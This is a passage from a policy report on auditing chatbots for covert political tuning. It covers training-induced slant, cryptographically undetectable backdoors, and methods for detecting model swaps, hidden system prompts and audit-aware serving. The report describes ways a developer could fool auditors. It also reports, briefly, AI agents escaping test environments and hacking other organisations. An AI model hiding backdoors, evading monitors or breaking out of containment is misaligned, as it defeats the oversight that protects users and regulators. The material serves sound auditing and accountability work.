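The reward models preferred left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones on taxation. If the tax plan in the running example is a Democratic proposal, truthfulness training could in principle bias the chatbot against it without anyone intending to. But Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, and a finished chatbot might show a smaller effect or none.

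Safety training may have a similar influence. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because avoiding harm, opposing discrimination and deferring to scientific evidence fit left-wing principles better than right-wing ones.

Safety training may push a model left even when its developers have no political aim, but Hagendorff's argument that it must do so is too strong. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, trained three open models to argue more like liberals or more like conservatives and found that this had little effect on how harmful their answers were. Hagendorff also traces the lean to the later stages of training, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of the open model OLMo 3 already took the same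 sides as the finished one.

The people who rate answers for a company could also pass on their opinions to its model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across the reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 for all groups and 0.83 for groups defined by political party. Similar pools of raters or similar training text might explain this, and Elle did not separate the two. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which left-wing raters would not easily explain.

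An accidental imbalance in the data can grow during training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They built 11 training sets, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and measured each model's lean as

agreement = *n*ᴰ / (*n*ᴰ + *n*ᴿ),

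where *n*ᴰ and *n*ᴿ count the answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. On questions covered by the training, the models generally ended up more lopsided than their data. A set with 70 per cent Democratic answers, for example, tended to produce a model that sided with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time. This amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues added ordinary tasks to the data, though it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

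Real training sets contain imbalances of this kind. Of the six datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, the one for OLMo 3's first round of fine-tuning leaned furthest left, although they classified under 3 per cent of its documents as politically slanted. A developer who had never thought about party politics could produce a partisan model by training on such data.

A company's model can also inherit a slant from another model. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues gave politically slanted teachers 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and trained students on the answers. The students acquired the teachers' slant in every comparison, although the data contained no opinion questions.

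Anthropic describes a related effect, in which a student model trained on its teacher's number sequences picks up the teacher's preference for owls, but only if both models share the same base. Liu and colleagues found that a political lean also passed from Llama teachers to Qwen and OLMo students, so a shared base does not seem necessary when the data consists of ordinary task answers. If the tax chatbot was trained on answers from another company's model, its owner might not know about the slant.

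### Correcting a bias and imposing one

A developer who believes a model leans too far left may push it right. Another developer may push a balanced model right to help a party. Both intend a political change, and they may use the same method.

Gaebler and colleagues show how simple the method can be. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separate criteria, of which they used 89, and had a language model score answers on each one. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To change the political lean, they added one adjustable term:

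reward = baseline + β × (conservative argument − liberal argument).

Raising β moved all three models to the right, including on political topics that the training had left out. The formula does not distinguish correcting a slant from imposing one. Suppose one model moves from −0.3 to 0 on a left-right scale, and another moves from 0 to +0.3. Both shift by 0.3, and the changes in their weights and activations could look much the same.

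An auditor can use the difference between the two models' positions only if people agree on which position is neutral. Phan and colleagues, who trained a model toward the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, warn that lopsided samples would skew what the model learns to treat as balanced. They also note that the midpoint on an issue need not be the position most people would accept.

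Companies do announce corrections. Hagendorff quotes a 2025 statement in which Meta says that leading models have historically leaned left and that "our goal is to remove bias from our AI models". A rightward shift in Meta's Llama models would fit that aim, though someone who disagreed about where the middle lies could still call it an imposed bias. But the statement is too broad to disclose a specific instruction, such as one to disparage a party's tax plan.

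An auditor can sometimes tell from a model's internals that later training overturned an earlier lean. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that all sided with Democrats after two stages of training. Some had also sided with Democrats after the first stage, while others had sided with Republicans. When the researchers scaled down the weight change from the last stage, 59 per cent of the Democratic answers became Republican in the models that had switched sides, compared with 1 per cent in the consistently Democratic models. An auditor with the right checkpoints could use this test to reconstruct what happened to a model, but not to learn why the developer reversed the lean.

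### Why most flagged models may be innocent

If covert tuning is rare, most of the companies accused because of a test result could be innocent, even if the test is accurate. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 fine-tuned models, and 20 of them have covert political tuning. If the test catches 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, it flags 18 covertly tuned models and 49 others. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how common covert tuning is.

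| Invented example | Covertly tuned | Innocent | Share of flagged models that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 | – |
| Flagged by the first test | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Flagged by a second, independent test as well | 16.2 | 2.45 | 13% |

The first test flags 67 models, 49 of which were not covertly tuned. A second test with the same accuracy, applied to those 67, would flag about 16 of the covertly tuned models and two or three of the others. Requiring both tests to flag a model therefore makes an accusation much more reliable, but misses about four covertly tuned models instead of two.

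The same calculation works with odds. The odds of covert tuning start at 20 to 980. Each positive result multiplies them by the test's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18:

(20 / 980) × 18 ≈ 0.37, and 0.37 × 18 ≈ 6.6.

Odds of 0.37 to 1 correspond to a probability of 27 per cent, and odds of 6.6 to 1 to 87 per cent.

The second multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. The errors of a probe and a comparison of weights probably aren't, because truthfulness training that moved a model left could trigger both tests. Suppose the second test also flags 60 per cent of the models that the first one flagged wrongly. That would leave about 29 wrongly flagged models alongside the 16 covertly tuned ones, and the probability of covert tuning would rise only from 27 to 36 per cent. A second test of the model therefore adds much less than a different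 kind of evidence, such as the company's instructions to the people who wrote its training data.

The same test result would justify more confidence if a regulator were investigating one chatbot because an employee had complained about secret political training. Given the complaint, the probability of covert tuning would be much higher than 20 in 1,000 even before the test.

### What an auditor provably cannot detect

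In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can use cryptography to hide certain backdoors from every auditor with realistic computing power. They studied classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might decide whether to approve or refuse a loan application. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key could reverse that decision by altering the application very slightly.

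A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if, for every efficient test *A*,

| Pr[*A* flags the backdoored model] − Pr[*A* flags a clean model] | is negligible,

where "negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem's size as that size grows.

Their black-box result applies to any classifier. An auditor who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one for which the backdoored and original versions give different outputs. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can forge without a secret key.

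The white-box result is stronger but applies to fewer kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even an auditor with the complete model and its training data cannot detect the backdoor in two simple types of model: one that learns from randomly generated features, and a network with a single hidden layer. The first proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a fully connected group of points planted in a large random graph. Neither proof covers the many-layered networks behind chatbots.

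A later result limits what a developer can hide by slipping examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If those examples can teach the model the rule, an auditor with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. This argument does not cover the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because there the trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting that one exists, and an auditor may struggle to collect the labelled examples.

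The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues does not show that a broad political tilt can be hidden. It requires a backdoored model to behave like a clean one on ordinary inputs, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. But a slant that influences the public has to appear in answers to ordinary questions. If the tuning made the chatbot more hostile in 5 per cent of its answers about the tax plan, 100 random questions about the plan would have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one such answer. Distinguishing those answers from natural variation would take more questions and a clean model for comparison, but cryptography would not prevent it.

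The theorem is more relevant to a secret loyalty that only insiders can activate. For instance, a chatbot might write propaganda for campaign staff who include a hidden signal in their prompts. Ordinary users would never send the signal, so the backdoor would not slant their answers.

### Evidence of intent

Openly one-sided training data can be strong evidence of intent. Thousands of questions about the tax plan in the company's files, each with a disparaging answer, would be hard to explain as an accident. But the final data may look harmless. Gaebler and colleagues generated several candidate answers to each question, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. They used the same questions and candidates whichever direction they pushed the model. An auditor who read only the chosen answers might find each of them reasonable, so the rejected candidates and the rule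 for choosing between them are worth requesting too.

Automated screening has found some planted loyalties in training data, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Reward instructions can state the aim more directly. In a reward like the one Gaebler and colleagues built, a political preference is a number attached to a named criterion, and a dated record of changes would show who raised it and when. Many companies instead train a reward model on thousands of human choices between answers, so there is no such number to inspect. An auditor could still have that reward model score matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements, as Fulay and colleagues did. The scores would show which side the training rewarded, though the preference might have come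 from the raters without anyone instructing them.

Internal messages are often the best evidence of why a company made a change. A message asking for harsher answers about the tax plan before an election would be hard to explain innocently. A message saying that users find the chatbot too favourable to the plan would be ambiguous, because the change could be a sincere correction. Auditors would then want to know whether anyone had measured the supposed bias before the change, and whether the company had treated complaints from the other side the same way.

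Investigators can compare these records with the rules a company has published for its models' behaviour. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes goals for political neutrality, and that Anthropic has published a system prompt asking its Claude models to be even-handed. If a company publicly promised to treat both parties equally but privately rewarded hostility to one of them, the published rules and the internal records together would be evidence of both intent and concealment. Not announcing a change is weaker evidence, since companies make many changes to their models without announcing them.

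An auditor who has the model but none of these records can still report how far the chatbot has moved against the tax plan, how that compares with the control models, and whether the company has offered an explanation. The auditor should call this finding an unexplained political shift rather than covert tuning.

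## Access each test needs and checks on what is being served

The access a company gives an auditor determines which of an audit's four questions the auditor can answer. An auditor with a copy of the weights can also run every test in the first three rows of this table on that copy.

| Access | Tests it allows | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Matched questions, scaffolded prompting | Which way do the answers lean? Have they changed since an earlier log? |
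| Token probabilities | Perplexity differencing, Diff Mining | Has the model changed, and on what subject? |
| Activations | Probes, features, crosscoders | Is an internal difference political? |
| Weights | Steering, further fine-tuning, introspection adapters | Does the difference affect the answers? |
| Earlier checkpoints | Weight subtraction, Activation Difference Lens | What did the later training change? |
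| Training data, reward instructions, internal messages | Searches for one-sided examples or orders | Did somebody intend the slant? |
| Serving system | Inspection of live prompts and steering code, attestation | Is the inspected model the one people use? |

Outsiders can rarely get even the second kind of access. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. That may be enough for perplexity differencing, which uses the probabilities of words the chatbot wrote, but Diff Mining compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

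### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that chat alone is too weak a basis for an audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They cannot tell the model's behaviour from that of a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

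In one of their examples, an auditor worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Through chat, the auditor can only collect examples of its answers. There would be better evidence against tailoring if a probe of the chatbot's activations could not distinguish users who claimed to be conservative from users who claimed to be liberal. In practice this test would seldom rule out tailoring, since the models that Törnberg and Schimmel questioned plainly registered what users said about their politics.

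Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, training data and internal test results. Even a complete copy of the weights does not include these.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box testing more moderately, as the minimum that any audit needs, because it shows how the system behaves in practice. It shows this only if auditors test the same service that the public uses.

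Later experiments give each side some support. In AuditBench, well-organised questioning identified the model that opposed AI regulation about as reliably as the best white-box tool. But steering tests by Cyberey and colleagues revealed a dependence on gender that an ordinary input-output test had missed. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise with human teams, the team with only API access failed to find the hidden objective, though one team's failure is weak evidence.

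The main argument for seeking more than chat access when investigating covert political tuning is the need to establish intent, which neither questioning the model nor using a probe can do.

### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit. For each, they varied how much of the model the probe could access, the number of queries and the probe's size.

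The first audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, a task similar to comparing a chatbot's ratings of two parties' tax plans. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is a property of the outputs.

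The second audit looked for a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes that used only the predictions did no better than guessing (AUC about 0.50). Adding the raw score and all three hidden layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

The third audit tried to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the average AUC was 0.90. With the layer nearest the output, it was 0.98 for 3,000 transcripts and 0.92 for only 100. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

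These results suggest that an auditor who already suspects a slant on tax should first ask for permission to send many more questions. An auditor who can negotiate some internal access might get most of the benefit from a single late layer. But the first two experiments used tiny classifiers with five input numbers, and none of the three experiments was about politics.

Extra access also helped much less when the auditor had trained on a different type of problem from the one being tested. With full access and the most data, the average AUC for lies was 0.99 on the type used in training but 0.67 on other types. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data generally made results on the other types worse.

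### Letting auditors in without giving the model away

Developers object that auditors could leak a model that was expensive to train, expose trade secrets or see users' private conversations. A model could leak even through an interface that returns only activations. If the interface returned both the input *m* and the output *Wm* of a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 columns, an auditor with 4,096 linearly independent inputs could solve for every number in *W*. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and propose a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

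Restricting the interface to one layer would reduce the risk. It could reduce it further by returning only the projection *w · h* onto a direction that the auditor supplies, which is all that a simple political probe needs. Some leakage has already happened with much less access. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to recover a model's internal dimensions and part of its final layer. Several large providers removed or restricted a feature that made such reconstruction possible, according to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

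OpenAI already offers a limited interface of this kind for fine-tuning. Customers can tune some of its models without receiving the weights, which is how Graham and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1. Casper and colleagues describe a broader proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model and data. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. None of these sources describes a commercial developer that offers outside auditors a general interface to its models' activations.

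On-site inspection lets auditors work with the real model while the weights stay on the company's machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors also routinely handle secrets, under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest laws. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

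AI companies have begun to give outsiders access, but with tight limits. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven agreed questions and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, a restriction that would have prevented an auditor from asking the tax chatbot about tax.

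Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 on embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside a company and have extensive access. Goyal and colleagues note that outside auditors tend to have less access but more independence.

Privacy seems the easiest objection to answer. Most of the tests in this report run on invented prompts or public text, so they need no user records. Training data may contain real conversations, but an auditor could search it on the company's premises and take away only counts and a few anonymised examples.

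A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that outside software cannot read or alter, could protect both sides. The company could load its weights, the auditor could load the tests, and the enclave would release only the agreed results. The hardware exists, but the examples below are about serving a model to customers, not political audits.

### Why clean weights do not clear a service

Even if the weights pass inspection, a hidden prompt, run-time steering or a swapped model can slant the answers users get. As Convovo found with Grok, outsiders may not see everything a model receives.

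A mismatch between the inspected model and the public service does not prove deceit, because accidental faults can also change what a service returns. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, yet they went unnoticed for weeks.

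A dishonest company could try to recognise an auditor's prompts and use the clean model only for those. Cai and colleagues describe this tactic, along with swapping models on a random fraction of requests. Tests of a served model therefore need to look like ordinary traffic and to work even when most answers come from the clean model.

### Testing which model answers

Model equality testing compares answers from a service with answers from the model it is supposed to be running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, let match(*a*, *b*) count the positions at which two answers contain the same token. The distance between the two sources is

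*D* = mean match(*a*, *a*′) + mean match(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × mean match(*a*, *b*),

where *a* and *a*′ come from the stated model and *b* and *b*′ from the service. Suppose answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average, but answers from different sources share 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates *D*. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give so large a distance, the service fails.

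With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

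*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to shadow APIs, unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of the official versions. The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

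Partial swaps are harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a large Llama model's answers with those of a compressed version, model equality testing did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method that uses prompts resembling ordinary traffic. It ranks each answer from the service among answers the auditor generates from the stated model. If the service is running that model, every rank should be equally common.

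Honest services differ too, because providers choose their own settings for randomness and repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They run each answer through the stated model and calculate

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σσ*ₜ*²).

Here *sₜ* measures how surprising the token at position *t* was under the model's predictions, *Hₜ* is the expected value of that surprise, and σ*ₜ*² is its variance. They adjust the assumed randomness setting to centre the scores for the whole batch, then count the answers with *z* above 3. In their main experiments, a service failed if the count out of 200 answers exceeded a limit, which ranged from five to eight depending on the set-up.

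The test by Mei and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent across 26 apparently honest services. When another model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test's median detection rate over 16 set-ups was 99 per cent. Model equality testing and the rank-based test detected none of the same swaps in the set-ups where Mei and colleagues compared them. But when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test by Mei and colleagues detected it only 33 per cent of the time with short answers, and almost never in one set-up with long answers. A politically tuned copy might resemble the stated model even more closely than an earlier release does.

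Mei and colleagues also treat some system prompts as legitimate settings. In 79 to 99 per cent of audits, their test flagged a service that openly adds its own prompt, but one service is weak evidence that the test would catch a political instruction. If the tax chatbot received a hostile instruction only when users mentioned tax, an audit using general questions, code and mathematics would almost certainly miss it. The auditor should include many ordinary questions about tax and analyse them separately.

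These methods need a trusted copy of the stated model, or at least trusted answers from it. Tests for change over time need only a record of the service's earlier behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities by sending the single letter "x" and comparing the probabilities of the first token with earlier ones. In their 2025 experiments, this could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was much harder to detect, and one step of it moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

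They then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, including one in Grok 4. xAI did not reply when they asked about it. Nobody outside xAI can tell from the probabilities whether the company altered the model, its instructions or its hardware.

The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text a model returns. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first word of the reply are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie. They found such prompts for 78 per cent of 131 services. While monitoring 53 services for 23 days, they identified eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced one Mistral model with another.

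| Test | Sample | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers | 77% detection at 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| API-TAIL | 200 answers | Median 99% detection of 10% swaps, at most 6.9% false alarms | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on one graphics processor |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 one-token answers from each period | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
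| Tied first words | 5 prompts, 3 answers each | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year, hourly |

The accuracy figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The yearly costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Frequent monitoring needs a stricter threshold than a single audit, because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year if run hourly.

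An auditor inspecting the tax chatbot's weights on site could combine the two kinds of test. The company would disclose its system prompt and settings, and the auditor would use them to generate answers from the inspected weights. Colleagues outside would then ask the public app the same questions. A clear difference in the answers on tax would suggest that the company had not disclosed something, although faulty equipment could also cause it. Repeating the comparison after the visit would help detect if the company later swapped the model.

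### Hardware attestation and mathematical proof

Hardware attestation can identify the files a server has loaded, whereas statistical tests give probabilities. A secure enclave calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software and weights and signs it with a key built into the chip. A user can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the audited model's.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced total output by 2.9 per cent and delayed the first token by 16 per cent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15 per cent. The larger models behind commercial chatbots run on many processors, so the slowdown may differ for them.

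Attestation requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company. It covers only what goes into the fingerprint, which for a political audit would have to include the weights, the system prompt, any steering code and the rules that route questions between models. Users would need to check the connection they actually use, because a company could otherwise keep one attested server just for inspectors.

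A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took several minutes to generate a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for every answer in a live chat, but might suit occasional checks of random answers. They also cite TOPLOC, which needs less computation because it uses compact fingerprints of the model's calculations, but still requires the company's cooperation.

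Both approaches can establish that a service runs the audited model. If that model is slanted, the proof will be equally valid.

### What an audit report should contain

Other people need to be able to check an auditor's reading of the internal evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) proposed a standard format in which each piece of evidence is a separate entry with its source and known weaknesses. The report has to cite particular entries for each finding and give a level of confidence.

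Yoo tested the idea on reports about laws and other policy texts, not on audits of a model's politics. A small AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, analysed 60 passages with different sets of evidence. Some sets included features and logit-lens readings taken from another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from the wrong passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

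| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports worse. Combining it with notes on the passage made them slightly more useful, perhaps because the notes kept the auditor's attention on the text, though the combined package was also much larger. When the auditor received the wrong evidence, 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct but badly misused that evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that it was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right would have missed the misuse.

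Yoo's auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might notice such mismatches. The test is still easy to reuse. An auditor of the tax chatbot could give a second analyst the features from a control model, labelled as the suspect model's, and see whether the analyst still reports hostility to the tax plan.

A report on the tax chatbot that others could check would contain at least:

- the fingerprint of the inspected weights, the dates of testing and the access the company allowed, including anything it refused or redacted
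- the full system prompt and settings, with the results of comparing the inspected model with the public app
- every prompt and answer behind each finding, alongside the answers of the reference and control models
- for each internal finding, the method, layer and direction used, and the effect on written answers of steering along that direction
- all the tests the auditor ran, including those that found nothing, with their false-alarm rates
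- the training records and messages that bear on intent, or a plain statement that the auditor did not see them.

Some of this material may be too sensitive to publish. The company could give it to a second auditor, who could rerun the analysis and publish whether the results matched.

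## Legal powers to inspect a model

The European Union has much stronger legal powers than the United States to inspect the internals of a commercial chatbot, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. American agencies can set conditions on the chatbots they buy and investigate companies that deceive consumers. Neither the EU's AI Act nor American consumer law contains a general ban on chatbots that favour a political party, so an agency that suspected political bias in the tax chatbot would need another legal reason to inspect it.

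### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models cover the models behind most chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its powers to do so took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information and escalates.

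Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act obliges a company to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. An annex to the Act specifies much of this documentation, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the training data came from. If the company behind the tax chatbot truthfully stated what its model was designed to optimise for, it would come close to admitting the slant.

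The AI Office can examine the model itself only on one of the two grounds in *Article 92* of the Act. Either the information already requested is not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

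Article 92 mentions access through an API and access to source code. An auditor could learn little from source code alone about a slant in the weights. The detailed rules adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also list model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify "the system state" while the model is running. That wording seems broad enough to include recording activations and steering, although the regulation uses neither term. The access can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees.

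The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. If the company never sees the test prompts, it cannot train its chatbot to recognise them. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help evaluators find a hidden system prompt or check that the public service runs the weights they inspected.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This might count against some of the best-qualified evaluators, since AI companies are among their main clients. The company whose model is being evaluated may object to an expert's appointment.

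*Article 101*, in the European Commission's official text, sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information. If the tax chatbot's owner gave evaluators false information about which checkpoint it was serving, it could be fined even if the slant broke no rule.

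After an evaluation, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, or request that the model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled (*Article 93*, European Commission's official text). In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also prompt an investigation through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A firm that had built a tax advice service on the slanted model could use this channel, but it would have to allege a breach of the Act's rules for model providers, which do not mention political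 balance.

A case unrelated to political tuning may be the first real test of these powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By 6 December the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

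Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. A broad reading of that exemption might also protect a company's unreleased experiments with political tuning, but would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that the public already uses.

### Whether a political tilt is a systemic risk

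A political slant would count as a systemic risk under the Act only if it were specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, had a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread at scale. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the Act, quotes this legal definition.

There is a good argument that covert tuning could qualify as a systemic risk. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks and also mentions harmful bias. The code requires its signatories to assess four specified risks, including "harmful manipulation", which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

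The requirement about advanced capabilities is harder to meet. Rozado built RightWingGPT cheaply from a model that is now old, so a company could argue that political slant is unrelated to advanced capabilities. The Commission could reply that a better model is more persuasive and has more users, which makes the same slant more dangerous. The company might then cite Velez and colleagues, who measured a very small effect from covert persuasion.

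A hidden slant across many political subjects in one of Europe's most popular chatbots would probably qualify, especially before an election, but a slant against one party's tax plan in a single country probably would not. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate an advanced model to investigate a risk, so it doesn't have to decide first whether a slant qualifies.

For a less advanced model, the office would need to suspect non-compliance before it could inspect. The duties that apply to every general-purpose model concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content. A company might break those rules if it left political tuning out of its documentation, but it might not if it described the tuning accurately to the regulator, even if it told the public nothing.

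The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That harm would be hard to prove if opinions shifted only slightly on average.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties that come with this designation start in January 2027, so researchers could not yet use them to study ChatGPT in December 2026.

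The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of search users in the EU at 159.1 million, above the threshold of 45 million. They point out that much ChatGPT use involves no search, and it is unclear whether the DSA's strictest duties cover those conversations. One argument is that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of the search engine.

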